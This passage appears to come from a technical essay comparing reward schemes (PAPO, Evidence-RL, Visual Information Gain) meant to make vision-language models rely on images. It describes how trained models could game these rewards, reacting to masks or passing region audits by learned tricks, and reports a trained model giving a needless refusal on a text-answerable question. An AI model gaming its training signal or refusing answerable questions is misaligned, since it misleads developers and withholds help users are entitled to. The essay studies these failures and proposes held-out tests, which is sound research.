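| Black rectangle over the mug | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Equal rectangle over the wall | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Mug repainted blue, kettle still red | 90% | 90% | 2% |

With random patches, the fall in probability grows from 10 points to 80, and the estimated divergence rises from 0.007 to 5.8. This model still gets the colour from the kettle, but by the measure used in training it has improved more than a model that gets the colour from the mug.

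The model's answer changes just as much when the rectangle covers the wall, so an audit like the one in *Evidence-RL* would give it no credit for its drop. But a model trained against that audit could learn a finer rule, such as lowering its confidence when a whole object's tokens look averaged but not when the background's do. It would then pass the irrelevant-region control as well.

A counterfactual pair exposes both versions of the problem. Repainting the mug leaves no mask to detect and keeps the kettle red, so either model answers "red" for both images and fails the pair. An image swap could miss the problem if the donor kitchen had a blue kettle beside its blue mug.

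An entropy penalty doesn't rule out this failure, since a model can switch to a confident refusal, which has low entropy. The trained model in *Evidence-RL* shows something similar. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank placeholder image, including one about the mass of a cement truck. The untrained model chose the sensible answer, while the trained one replied "Cannot determine from image". The paper presents this as the intended behaviour, which is reasonable for questions about a picture, but the truck question didn't need one. The paper gives only examples of such replies. Like other refusals, they would also enlarge the drop in a blank-image test.

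### Keeping one perturbation out of training

A model that has learned to read the mug should give answers that follow the mug under changes it never trained on, unlike one that has learned only to react to masks. Researchers can tell the two apart by reserving one kind of perturbation for testing. It has to be a different kind from those used in training, because a test with 80% of the patches black would still reward a model that detects black patches. Developers also have to avoid using it to choose settings and checkpoints, or they will gradually select for models that do well on that test.

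The three methods fall short of this to different degrees. The entries for Visual Information Gain cover the paper's main experiments.

| Method | Perturbation used for training | Different perturbation at test | Irrelevant-region control | Blind training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Random black patches | Noise images with text-only questions | None reported | None reported |
| Evidence-RL | Averaged tokens in one region | Blank images, examples only | Yes, as part of the reward | None reported |
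| Visual Information Gain | Blurred image | False captions | None | None |

PAPO's noise test checks whether an irrelevant image distracts the model from a question it can answer from text. At 7B, the PAPO model scored 50.6% and the GRPO model 50.8%, so the PAPO model wasn't noticeably distracted, but this doesn't show whether it uses relevant images correctly. Lee and Hwang's false-caption test is more useful. They paired each photograph with a misleading description, and the model trained on selected data kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one. This suggests that it relies less on text, though it doesn't show which part of the photograph it used.

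Blind training would be a useful control for PAPO because any advantage over blind GRPO would have to come from the entropy penalty. If every training image is black, masking it changes nothing, so the divergence is always zero. For the evidence reward, a better control would be to train with the boxes of random objects, given what Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan found with irrelevant regions. *Evidence-RL* tests its signal with random boxes but reports no training run with them.

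Developers can also keep every perturbation available for testing by changing the questions instead of the reward. Ye and colleagues did this with plots that make the image necessary. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* takes a similar approach with ordinary images. One set of its questions comes from a model that received only the picture, and the paper checks that the questions need the image by removing it.

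All three training methods favour answers or examples that depend on the image over those that text priors, answer-option cues or leaked captions can explain. Their effect on image-side and joint shortcuts depends on the perturbation. In the invented dog benchmark, black patches darken a bright photograph, so the brightness model changes its answer and receives PAPO's bonus. Averaging the tokens that show the dog barely changes the brightness, so the region audit gives that model little credit. Blurring leaves the average brightness almost unchanged, so examples that a model solves by brightness get a low VIG and may drop out of the training data.
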